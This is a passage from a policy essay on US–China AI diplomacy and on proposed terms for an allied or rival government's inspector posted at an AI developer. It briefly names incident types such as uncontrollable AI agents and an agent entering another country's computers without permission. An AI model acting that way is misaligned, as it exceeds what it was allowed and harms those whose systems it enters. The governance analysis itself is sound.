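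The US and Chinese governments both rejected Amodei's September call to slow down. Two days after his essay, President Trump called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reported. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had also argued for keeping chip restrictions on China, and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook".

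On the Trivium China Podcast, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argued that China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. The programme also raised the possibility that a major AI incident would not bring inspectors in. Judging by its conduct during Covid-19, China might instead keep outsiders away and not share what had happened.

Chinese advisers took a similar line in early December, after Amodei and Sam Altman renewed their calls for a slowdown. They opposed slowing down but favoured working with the United States on safety. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered above all. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil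 aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

The two governments have made some progress in talking to each other about AI. Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the US administration changed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first new talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. At a summit in Washington a few days later, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

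Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, called the channel an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported that he wanted both sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no government. In November he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in that article, asked whether the agreement defines an incident and who will be at each end of the line. A modest definition would cover any AI agent that enters computers in the other country without permission. Either side could report such an intrusion without describing its model.

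After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump's position on regulation is unclear. He declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but Mint cites a Fox News report that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations.

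On December 5, MI6 head Blaise Metreweli proposed a similar hotline between the West and China. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* noted that neither Washington nor Beijing had announced whether their channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

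Even with goodwill, neither government has an obvious body to send inspectors or receive them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the skills to test models and the authority are held by different agencies. CAISI can evaluate an American model but can't stop its release, and China has no evaluator with clear powers. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a mix of technical exchanges and political oversight, beginning with cyber and biological risks. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

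Exchanges between technical staff would be a more realistic start, though they are politically fragile. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories compared methods of guarding nuclear material in the 1990s, until accusations of Chinese spying ended the programme in 1999.

### A posting for B's representative

B is an ally of A, so it can ask for more than the United States and China are likely to grant each other. The table lists terms for B's resident representative and stricter ones for a rival's inspector.

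| Term | Ally's representative | Rival's inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | B names three candidates; A and the developer may each reject one | Each side approves a list a year ahead and can't reject anyone on it on the day of a visit |
| Licence | A licenses named subjects before the posting starts, so that the deemed-export rule doesn't stop her work | The host shows her nothing that needs a licence |
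| Rooms | A desk in the developer's building, with an escort outside an agreed area | Declared data centres only, always with an escort, in rooms she picks at random |
| Devices | None of her own; the developer lends a laptop that stays in the building | Only measuring equipment that both sides have examined |
| Reports | A and the developer clear the text within three working days | A fixed form with boxes to tick |
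| Numbers | Two people from B at the developer, two from A at B's institute | Equal numbers and equal days on site |

If B names three candidates and at most two can be rejected, B always gets someone it chose. B should post two people so that one is there when the other is ill or on leave, and replace them at different times so that each newcomer can learn from the one who stays.

Unlike an embedded evaluator, B's representative can bring B's secret tasks to a test and guard them while it runs, pass on a warning from B's intelligence services, and speak for B's government in an emergency. The evaluator is better suited to judging the developer's research, having wider access and probably more technical skill. The two should be free to talk, but the evaluator should not give the representative anything that her licence doesn't cover.

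Clearing a report takes time, so the inspector also needs a few messages that nobody may delay. Four would be enough: access is normal, access has been refused, a serious incident has occurred, or B should send a notice of breach. Each message carries only two bits of information, far too little to describe a training method.

An inspector whom country B sends to a developer in country A needs some legal protection, but less than full diplomatic immunity. Full immunity would prevent the developer from suing her if she passed on a trade secret, while without any immunity, A's police could arrest her over a report that A's government disliked. A and B could protect her for official acts only, with B's government accepting liability for any secret she leaks and agreeing to arbitration. If A is the United States, B should also announce the posting publicly, because American law requires most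 people who act there under a foreign government's direction to notify the Attorney General, but exempts representatives whom their government openly acknowledges.

Equal numbers of inspectors were a natural rule for Votkinsk and Utah, because the Soviet Union and the United States both had missile factories. B may have no leading developer for A's people to visit, but it does hold test transcripts, drafts and vulnerability reports from A's developer. A's two representatives could therefore work at B's institute and check how well it protects these documents. This would give the developer some protection in return for hosting B's staff. If the United States and China exchanged equal numbers of inspectors, the side that is ahead would still lose more, because it has more to reveal.

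The representative's most important power may be the right to record a refusal. Whenever the developer or A's government refuses a request, she notes the date, the general subject, who refused and the reason given. An entry might read: "12 March, internal cyber results for the new model, refused by the developer, trade secret." The entry reveals no secret, so it goes to B without clearance. The developer then has five working days to offer other proof, as a host state must under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If it offers none, B can require the safeguard test, as it could after a score above 20.

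The same rule should cover informal requests from A's government. When the White House asked companies in September 2026 to withhold their newest models from AISI, the public learned of the request from a news report. A representative at one of those companies could have recorded the refusal the same day.

Country A can expel country B's inspector at any time, as it can any diplomat. B should therefore have the right to name a successor within ten days, and the developer should agree not to release a new model in B until someone has taken up the post. Otherwise A could expel the inspector just before the release she was there to check.
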